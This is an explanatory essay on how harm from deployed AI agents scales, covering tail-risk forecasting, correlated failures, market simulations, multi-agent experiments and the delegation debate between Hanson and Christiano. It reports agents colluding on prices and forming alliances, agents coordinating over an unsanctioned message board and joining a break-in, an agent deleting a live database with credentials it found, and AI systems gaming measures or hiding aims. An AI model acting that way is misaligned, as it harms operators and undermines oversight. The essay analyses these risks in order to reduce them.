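The chance of failure differs greatly between tasks, and much of the danger comes from the few worst ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate the risk from such tasks before they turn up. They measured the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each of several hundred requests, even if it had not yet given one. They then used the ten highest probabilities and a result from the statistics of extreme events to predict the highest probability among many more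 requests.

The method used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of its misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests, it underestimated the danger about a third of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)* describes a similar approach that uses 30% of 7,725 requests to predict the risk in the rest.

Both methods, like ordinary trials, need test requests that resemble real use. Jones and colleagues mostly studied how models that are now old responded to questions about dangerous substances, although they also forecast power-seeking actions. A developer could try the same approach on agents by rerunning sample tasks many times.

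### When many agents fail together

The calculations so far assume that failures are unrelated. A shared failure is a single fault that affects many agents at once because they use the same model, software or rule. Shared failures can leave the average loss unchanged while making the worst years far worse.

Take 10,000 deployments, each an agent that one company runs for a year. Each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000, so the average total is 10,000 × 0.01 × $100,000, or $10 million a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from this average, depends on whether the failures are related. For a single deployment:

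variance = $100,000² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 million (in squared dollars)

The square root of this is a standard deviation of about $9,950. For *N* deployments, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between any two of them:

variance of the total = *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²

The first part comes from random variation in each deployment's harm, and the second from pairs of deployments failing together. If ρ is zero, only the first part remains, and the standard deviation is √10,000 × $9,950, or about $1 million. The total will then fall between $7 million and $13 million in nearly every year.

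A correlation of 0.05 raises the standard deviation of the total loss to about $22 million, more than twice the average loss. At that correlation, when one deployment fails, the chance that any other particular one fails rises from 1% to about 6%. Each pair adds little to the variance, but 10,000 deployments form almost 100 million ordered pairs, so the second part of the variance is about 500 times as large as the first.

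| Deployments | Average yearly loss | Standard deviation, independent failures | Standard deviation, correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 million | $1.0 million | $22 million |
| 20,000 | $20 million | $1.4 million | $45 million |

Doubling the number of deployments doubles the average total loss, whether failures are independent or correlated. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows by only 41%, so the loss per deployment becomes more predictable and an insurer would welcome the extra customers. If they are correlated, the standard deviation doubles too, and extra customers give the insurer almost no protection.

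Different patterns of good and bad years can produce the same correlation, and one simple pattern fits these numbers. In 19 years out of 20, about 0.5% of deployments fail and the total loss is $4.9 million. In the other year, a shared fault raises the failure rate to 10.7% and the loss to $107 million. The average is still $10 million a year, but there is a 60% chance that ten years of records contain no bad year, and anyone relying on such records would think agents were half as costly as they are. If the number of deployments doubles, the loss in a bad year rises to $214 million. Harm per deployment and the chance of a bad year stay the same, but a loss that was previously impossible now has a 5% chance of happening each year.

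The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration, since nobody has published a measured value for agents' failures. Operators and developers can affect the actual correlation. For example, a developer that first releases a new model to 1% of its customers may discover a fault before it can reach the rest.

### Correlation between different models

Using several companies' models protects against shared failures only if the models make different mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by giving seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then checked whether the behaviour that this response didn't explain was correlated across the models.

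It did, and more so among more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. Averaging across the models could remove only about half of the variance that a single model showed, however many copies took part. This follows from the variance formula above, which for an average becomes:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second remains.

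The finding about companies is weaker than the finding about capability. Seven models make 21 pairs, and at most four of those paired models from the same company, so the test could easily have missed a company effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are weaker evidence for a capability effect than 21 separate observations would be. Most of the models were small and inexpensive.

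Ross and colleagues then simulated a market that mixed AI traders with traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, raising the proportion of them brought the price closer to the true value, because they all corrected the same errors. In a second version, every AI trader read eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders in this version were AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when all of them traded at random.

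Whether similar behaviour helps or harms therefore depends on what the agents have in common. The test was severe because the comments all agreed and included instructions to trade on the lower value, so they were more like planted instructions than ordinary bad news. But agents that search the web for the same facts could face a milder version of this problem.

### Kohli's simulation of AI wealth advisers

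Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, examined how market losses would change if more people let AI agents manage their savings. The simulated market contains 20 large American companies' shares, with returns drawn from 8,312 days of real data between 1990 and 2022. Every client has an agent that does the following:

1. It forms a view of each share. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the company that provides the model, and part is specific to the client. The agent also expects recent price trends to continue.
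2. It adjusts the client's portfolio to fit this view, but only on days when the client talks to it. Clients do so more often after large market moves.
3. It runs an automatic risk check every day. Half the agents reduce their shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them when the client's savings have fallen more than 15% from their peak.
4. It makes any trades immediately.

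The agents' trades move prices, and the new prices feed into the next day's risk checks. A fall in prices can therefore set off selling that lowers them further.

Kohli based model providers' market shares on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. Kohli took the similarity between models from the experiment by Ross and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Nobody knows how much of the market agents manage, so Kohli tried shares from 1% to 15%.

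The main measure is the tail loss, which is the five-day market fall caused by agents that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. It was 0.62% of the market's value when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%. The tail loss rose by 0.47% for each 1% relative increase in the agents' share (an elasticity of 0.47), so doubling the share raises the loss by about 39%. This is close to a square-root relationship, in which quadrupling the share doubles the loss.

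The elasticity of 0.47, which is close to a square root, depends heavily on how prices respond to orders. In Kohli's model, prices respond to the square root of the agents' outstanding orders, a pattern that researchers have found in real markets. When Kohli made the response proportional instead and gave every agent a risk rule, raising the agents' share from 5% to 20% increased the tail loss from 3.08% to 10.52%, which implies an elasticity of nearly 0.9. We can't apply the 0.47 figure to deleted files or leaked data, because nothing like the square-root response of prices applies there.

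How the agents traded also affected losses. Kohli compared them with an older kind of automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered days. The agents caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail loss as the older kind, although the margin of error was wide.

### Two independent advisers, however many clients

A million clients in Kohli's model hold views that vary together about as much as those of two independent investors. The formula for this effective number is:

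effective number = *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ ρ. Kohli assumes that 60% of the variation in a client's view comes from the model and 40% from the client's own circumstances. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers. The other 52% is common only to clients of the same provider, and two randomly chosen clients have the same provider 66% of the time. The correlation between their views is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49, so the effective number cannot exceed about 2.0. Even with very many tiny providers, it would reach only 3.5. By the same formula, the 10,000 deployments with a correlation of 0.05 carry as much relative risk as 20 independent ones.

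In the simulation, having more providers did not make market crashes milder. An agent that wants to buy one share usually sells another to do so, so agents with the same views crowd into the same companies without selling the market as a whole. The market-wide falls came from risk rules that made many agents sell at the same moment. The table shows what happened when Kohli changed different parts of the system, with agents managing 5% of the market.

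| Change | Effect on tail loss | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No change | ±5 |
| Large random differences added to agents' views | +12% | ±4 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| Daily cap on agents' trading after a surge | −35% | ±4 |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% | ±6 |
| Spread trades, cap and different settings together | −63% | ±4 |

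The three measures together cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients. The best single measure depended on the rule. Using different settings worked well for rules that respond to volatility, and spreading out the trades worked better for rules that respond to a client's losses.

Having several providers still helps when one of them fails. Kohli gave the agents a false, pessimistic view of the market for five days. When the error affected only the largest provider, with 80% of clients, the market fell by up to 1.05%. When it affected one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 0.19%. When every provider had the same error, the market fell by about 1.2%, regardless of the number of providers.

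Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but made the 2008 low slightly shallower, because they sold early and were buying again before the bottom. They did the most damage in fast crashes. Volatility in ordinary times hardly changed, so a regulator watching only ordinary volatility would have missed the risk. Across 240 simulated markets, a measure of how much the agents' combined trading varied and how strongly it moved prices explained 56% of the later variation in tail losses. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of providers explained none.

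These results come from a simulation by one independent researcher, Kohli, who used Claude to help write the software and the paper and has released the code and data for others to check. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulated market has no bonds or small companies. It also has no professional traders who spot the agents' selling and bet against it, and such traders could soften or worsen the falls. Kohli tested the forecasting measure only on markets generated by the same simulation. The distinction between views and rules is more believable than the exact percentages, because it has a clear mechanism and survived many changes to the assumptions.

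For other agents, the equivalent of a risk rule might be a shared default setting. If thousands of companies use the same harness, and it retries failed payments immediately, a short outage at a payment company could set off a flood of requests. Making each agent wait a random time before retrying would prevent this, but buying models from different developers would not.

### Failures between agents

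In the examples so far, agents affect each other only through a common fault or a common market. Agents that exchange messages, hand over work or compete for the same resources can also fail in ways that no single agent would. This could make harm grow faster than use. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 20 agents form 190, so if every pair has the same chance of a harmful interaction, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the harm. But if each agent deals with only three others, the harm only doubles. One incident may also trigger others, as in the Hawkes process described earlier.

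Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for such failures in 15 kinds of simulated work. In one experiment, three agents sold identical goods that cost $10 each to supply. In each of ten rounds, the agents set their prices and could message each other, and the cheapest seller won the sale. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, and competition should have pushed prices down towards $10. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed high.

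This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the agents were also advised to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they had both that advice and a patient, long-term personality. The experiment shows that agents can settle on high prices without being told to, but not how often they do or whether the personality matters. If the last two sets of instructions had the same effect, their three collusive runs would still all fall in one set by chance about 17% of the time.

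In a second experiment, three agents, A, B and C, each had a job to run on a computer they shared. Each job needed ten hours, in stages of six and four, and only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A moved C ahead of B, and in some runs it described this as creating an ally. C often returned the favour. When these moves were free, A and C tended to finish their jobs while B did not. Charging $80 per move shortened these alliances.

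Huang and colleagues classify this as a failure because two agents captured a scarce resource. But under the rules of the experiment, if no agent had jumped the queue, all three would have finished the first stage in 18 hours and none would have had the resources for the second. The alliance was unfair to B, but it allowed two jobs to be completed instead of none. Whether that counts as harm depends on what the operator wanted, so an operator has to decide in advance how its agents should share resources.

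A more ordinary risk is that a rule gets lost when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the shop tells one agent to refund only customers who paid tax twice, and this agent passes a list of orders to a second agent without the condition. The second agent follows its instructions and refunds everyone on the list. *EAIR (2026)* examines how a company's rules get lost in this way as agents hand over work, approve each other's requests or delegate tasks.

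An agent's mistake also helps predict later mistakes by the agents that receive its work. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* tested a method that estimates how likely each agent is to be wrong and passes this estimate along the chain. When agents worked one after another, tracking risk over several steps improved the method's score for telling wrong steps from right ones by 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is small and, like the clustered errors that Yan and colleagues studied, doesn't prove that one mistake causes another.

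*Agentic Microphysics (2026)* describes experiments in which populations of agents settled on common conventions and developed group biases that the agents did not show when tested alone. A developer that tests one agent at a time would miss these biases.

*Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, warns that many studies unfairly compare a group of agents with a single request to one model, and calls for comparisons that give both sides the same amount of computing. Claims about harm have the same problem. OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board in the weeks around the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody can tell how much of the damage came from their communication, and how much from many persistent agents attempting the same badly designed task, without rerunning the test with the board removed.

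## Whether the number of agents is the right measure of risk

Counting agents forecasts harm well only if each extra agent adds about as much danger as the one before. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is roughly how delegation works. Others think the danger depends more on how fast organisations change, on what a few very capable systems can reach, or on how many agents work together.

### Hanson, Christiano and the cost of delegating

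Hanson was answering the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described two ways people could lose control of AI, one gradual and one that could end in a sudden breakdown.

One risk comes from training AI systems on goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can teach a system to lower the number of reported crimes, but that number also falls if the system hides crimes. At first, people would notice this and correct the measure. As AI took over more work, the corrections would become too complicated for people to make without AI, which would itself be trained on another measure. People might get richer for years while losing influence over where society was heading.

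The second comes from training, which keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because good scores earn it more responsibility. A test may therefore not distinguish it from one that shares people's goals. Christiano did not know how common such systems would be. Society might eventually depend on so many of them that it couldn't recover if they failed together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack.

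Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have studied delegation for decades. In their terms, a principal delegates work to an agent, which can be a lawyer or a machine. The principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, and so gets less than a perfect agent would deliver. Hanson finds it easy to believe that this loss grows roughly in proportion to the amount of work.

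Suppose the online shop's agents do work worth $100,000 a year and their failures cost the shop 5% of that, so it keeps $95,000. If it doubles the work and the lost share stays the same, it keeps $190,000. Doubling would leave the shop worse off only if the lost share rose above 52.5%. Hanson reads Christiano as predicting such a jump for all of humanity, and knows of no research on delegation that supports it. Economists who study delegation usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest losses. Hanson also suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with cleverer advisers.

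Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher, answered with examples of real monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England lost the throne to his protector, Richard III, and the child king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya was deposed by his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study settings where a court or a rival will punish an agent for betrayal, whereas in politics there is sometimes nobody who can.

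A commenter objected that Armstrong had picked only failures. To test Hanson's claim, we would have to know whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. The objection is fair. Armstrong's examples show that delegation can fail catastrophically, but not that cleverer advisers make this more likely. The discussion under his post also exposed a weakness in Hanson's evidence. If every model assumes a perfectly rational agent, the models can't show what happens as agents get smarter. Hanson's supporters can answer that critics can always find an untested assumption in a theory, and that this is no reason to ignore the theory.

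### What the economics of delegation predicts for AI agents

Hanson lists several things that make delegation harder, some of which apply to AI agents. Losses tend to be larger when agents can hide more of what they know and do, are hard to replace, or can coordinate easily. An operator can replace one copy of a model with another in seconds, which should keep losses down. Hadfield and Koh add that developers can, at least in principle, train AI agents not to shirk, whereas most people dislike work.

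Coordination among AI agents could make losses grow faster than the work they do. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents may be able to read each other's source code before deciding how to act, and so make commitments that people can't. OpenAI's agents had already coordinated through a message board that nobody had given them. So it isn't clear from Hanson's list that losses from AI agents will stay in proportion to their work.

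Losses can also exceed the value of the work. The agent at PocketOS was fixing a mismatched credential, a job worth perhaps a few dollars, when it deleted the company's live database. In the shop example, a lost share of 5% could be the average of many years with small losses and one year in which the agents lost several times what they produced.

Whether losses stay proportional to the number of agents may also depend on the agents making unrelated mistakes. In Hadfield and Koh's shopping example, market prices still reflect what people want even if agents buy the wrong things, as long as each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and don't lean in one direction. If the agents share a bias towards one marketplace, prices shift for everybody.

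*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) takes the middle position that economists' tools suit these problems even when the agents deceive people. It applies principal-agent theory both to people who delegate to models and to models that delegate to other models, and finds that economists already have terms for some kinds of secret sabotage. That is a good reason to build new economic models of AI delegation, but it doesn't show how large the losses will be.

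Armstrong's question about punishment already matters in practice. A court can't fine an agent, so it has to hold a company responsible. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law doesn't yet make AI companies answer properly for what their systems do. An operator can still revoke an agent's credentials, a stronger power than most employers have over a dishonest manager, but this works only as long as the operator notices the problem and can manage without the agent.

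Christiano's deeper worry is that this second condition will stop holding. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. This could happen even if the loss on each task never rose. The number of agents matters here because it affects whether people can go back, so an operator should know how long its work could continue with the agents switched off.

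Hanson's view fits ordinary losses such as wrong refunds and deleted files, where the victim notices, the operator can respond and the business survives. It would count against his view if customer records showed the loss per task rising as agents became more capable. Christiano's first scenario would look less likely if audits kept finding that more capable agents gamed their measures less, and if people could still do those audits without relying on AI. Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in simulated security tasks. That is mildly encouraging, but a system good at hiding its aims might produce the same result.

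### Slow organisations and unreliable agents

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want reforms that would speed up such institutions while keeping the stability they provide.

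They also think that society can't rely on well-behaved models alone, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence. For agents, resilience would include backups that an agent can't delete and staff who can still take bookings by hand. Both measures protect an operator whether a failure comes from a bad model, a careless employee or a criminal.

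Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They wrote that adoption in high-stakes work lags far behind invention, largely for safety reasons. If that holds for agents, the riskiest uses should grow most slowly, and total harm should grow more slowly than the number of agents.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether agents are getting dependable enough for such work. Narayanan is also an author, so this is not independent support. The researchers evaluated 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, introduced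 faults and changed the format of the data.

They measured consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, its score for that task is:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on 60% of attempts at every task scores 0.04. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the other 40% scores 1. Both have the same average success rate, but the shop could find out which tasks the second agent can't do and give those to a person. It would have to check all of the first agent's work.

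Over 24 months, reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones, although the models became much more accurate. Many models still did worse when the researchers only reworded a request. Their estimates of how likely they were to be right improved. They also broke rules much less often, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

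That last improvement is easy to miss because Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score. They did so reasonably, since an average can hide a rare disaster, but it means their finding that reliability has hardly improved doesn't apply to agents' worst behaviour. The tests also involved no attackers, used another AI model to judge rule-breaking, and covered models older than the best ones now in use.

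Rabanser and colleagues think an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does alone. Coding assistants spread widely despite their flaws because a person reviewed the code before it took effect. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be useful as an assistant but unfit to run unattended. If operators act on this, they will keep unreliable agents away from large payments and live databases, and the average loss will stay small even as use grows.

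### Has adoption been slow enough?

Adoption has been slow in some places and very fast in others. The share of smaller organisations scaling up agents stayed at 22% for a year in McKinsey's survey, which supports Kapoor and colleagues. But the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in five months. An individual can install an agent in an afternoon without waiting for a committee's approval, so slow organisational approval protects a hospital much more than a programmer's laptop.

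People also come to trust agents quickly. Experienced users of Claude Code were more than twice as likely as beginners to let it act without manual approval in a given session. This may be sensible if they have learned which tasks it handles well. But people can also grow comfortable after a few hundred sessions without trouble, and that many sessions are unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000.

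The argument also assumes that operators know what they have entrusted to an agent. Crane never decided to trust an agent with PocketOS's live data, but the agent found a token that gave it access. An operator may assign tasks cautiously and still put at risk everything the agent can reach.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably protects people from an AI takeover for now, but will close. Even now, unreliability limits an agent much less when it can keep trying than when each mistake harms the operator. An agent too unreliable to manage a shop's refunds could still break into a computer system. If it succeeds on only 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of getting in at least once in 100 attempts.

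Kapoor and colleagues' position fits harms that come through institutions, such as bad lending decisions or lost jobs, because these grow only as fast as organisations hand work to agents. It would be hard to defend if banks and hospitals began giving agents irreversible powers within months of each new release. It would also be weaker if AI greatly accelerated AI research, since that would require changes at only a handful of companies. Kapoor and colleagues are running tests for this possibility. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such open-ended work and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly.

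### One capable system in a laboratory

Many safety researchers think the worst outcomes have little to do with how many people use agents. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, described the concern in its 2025 report on internal deployment. A developer can use its most capable system for AI research long before releasing it, with few outsiders watching. If that system had hidden aims, it could influence later models. A small group with sole access to such a system could also gain great power before anyone else noticed.

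Christiano's *What failure looks like* assumes that AI is spread widely through the economy, but he added that if progress were fast enough, the same basic problems would occur inside a single AI laboratory. The number of customers would then be almost useless as a measure of the risk.

A single AI system could pose more risk than a million others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million ordinary agents each do an average of $60 of damage a year, or $60 million in total. One system inside a laboratory has a small chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. If that chance is above 0.006%, or about one in 17,000, the laboratory system adds more expected harm than all the ordinary agents combined. No record of past incidents can rule out a probability that small, so people have to judge it from what the system can do and what it can reach. This reliance on judgment is the argument's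 weakness, because two sensible people can choose probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand.

In the incidents of 2026, an internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Outside testers also found that OpenAI's monitoring was less complete on one internal route to its stronger models than for its ordinary coding agents, although this argument implies it should be more complete there. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use.

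A developer can see its own agents' reasoning, stop them all and take the model out of use, as OpenAI did in July, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on thousands of private computers. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each, but thought some risk would remain even then.

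Kapoor and colleagues criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics for assuming that superintelligence would easily overcome the slow human institutions it has to work through. Their objection is convincing for a system that has to run clinical trials or build factories, but much weaker for one that only needs to copy itself, steal credentials or alter the training of its successor, because all of that happens on computers the developer already owns.

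User numbers do not measure the harm from concentrated power. Myerson warns that AI's economic benefits may come with a concentration of global power that could undermine political institutions, and thinks the countries that adopt the technology first will need the most caution. This could happen without any agent malfunctioning, because a perfectly obedient system would be enough if only a few people could give it orders.

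Evidence against the laboratory argument would have to come from the developers. They could give several generations of increasingly capable internal models broad access, monitor them completely, and have outside testers deliberately tempt them to take unauthorised actions. If the testers found such actions becoming steadily rarer, the fear of hidden aims would be harder to defend. The worry about concentrated power would remain, because it depends on who controls the system.

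### Davenport's proposal to outlaw large swarms

What a laboratory calls "one system" is seldom a single agent. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, cites this in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) as one sign that swarms are growing, and argues that governments should outlaw large ones. He doesn't oppose agents in general, but he thinks they need a person supervising them, and that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten".

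Davenport's main example is the Hugging Face break-in. By his account, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately but exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the break-in. He also cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who draw on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources. They consider ease of monitoring the most important factor in whether such governance can work. They hope agents can monitor each other but admit that nobody has worked out how. Davenport concludes that people have to do the monitoring.

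The number of agents doesn't by itself determine whether people can keep up. The workload is:

checks per hour = agents × tool calls per agent per hour × share a person must check

The table assumes that each agent makes 360 tool calls an hour, or one every ten seconds. The 0.8% is the share of calls that looked irreversible in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents.

| Agents | Tool calls an hour | Share a person must check | Checks an hour |
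|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,600 | 100% | 3,600 |
| 10 | 3,600 | 0.8% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 360,000 | 0.8% | 2,880 |
| 1,000 | 360,000 | 0.008% | 29 |

Ten agents are already too many if a person has to read every call, since a new call arrives every second. If the person checks only irreversible calls, ten agents produce one about every two minutes, which is demanding but possible. A thousand agents would produce irreversible calls no more often than that if the operator's limits on access made them a hundred times rarer per agent.

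But this calculation treats each call separately, so it leaves out what agents do together. A larger group has more chances to find a weakness. If each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% in a group of ten and 70% in a group of 1,200. If the agents share a message board, one agent's discovery quickly becomes available to them all. This is the best argument for Davenport's limit, and it doesn't depend on how many calls a person can read.

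### Number, speed or access?

A limit of ten agents would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, where a single agent made a single request. It also would not have prevented the deletion of William Baude's lecture notes or the false murder tip. Narrower access would have prevented all three. A delay before destructive actions would have helped with the two deletions if a person had received an alert and understood it, but a delay alone would not have shown that the plausible witness statement in the murder tip was invented.

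The agents' access, number and speed all contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents needed a route to the internet before they could attack anything, and their number gave them more chances to find one and share it. Speed probably mattered least, because the break-in developed over several days and the responders' main problem was understanding what they were seeing.

Access is therefore most plausibly the basic cause of the risk. Running more agents creates more chances for failure, and their speed determines whether anyone can step in. Davenport's limit suits harms that need many agents, such as coordinated break-ins or propaganda from thousands of fake accounts, but is poorly suited to deletions and leaks.

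A legal limit on the number of agents would also be hard to enforce. A company could split 10,000 agents into 1,000 groups of ten that still shared files, or run ten agents a hundred times as fast. Agents often start other agents to handle part of a job, so even an honest operator might not know its total at any moment. Criminals would ignore the law. The limit would also forbid some large groups that are fairly easy to contain, such as agents that search for mathematical proofs on computers with no internet connection. A computer can check their proofs, so nobody needs to follow every step the agents took.

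The way a group is organised may matter more than its size. *Agent swarms*, from the British environment department Defra, describes a trial in which agents with different jobs, such as research and fact-checking, worked on policy analysis under a central coordinator, and a person approved the result. That design gives a supervisor one place to look. The trial was only a proof of concept, though, and a coordinator that handled thousands of agents would be a single point of failure.

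In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue for rules that cover the whole environment in which agents meet. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If nobody penalises the ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Agents that follow the rules could similarly lose out to those that ignore them, even in small groups, and a cap on numbers would not change that. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) suggests that rogue agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms. If so, the habits a group develops could matter as much as its size.

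Researchers could test Davenport's claim by giving groups of ten, 100 and 1,000 agents the same task, tools and total number of tool calls in a sealed copy of a company's network, with and without a way to communicate. If unauthorised actions per tool call rose with the size of the group, the number of agents would itself be a cause, and a legal limit would make more sense. If they rose only when the agents could communicate, operators could keep the large groups and block the messages. If they depended mainly on which credentials the agents could find, a limit on numbers would leave most of the danger in place.
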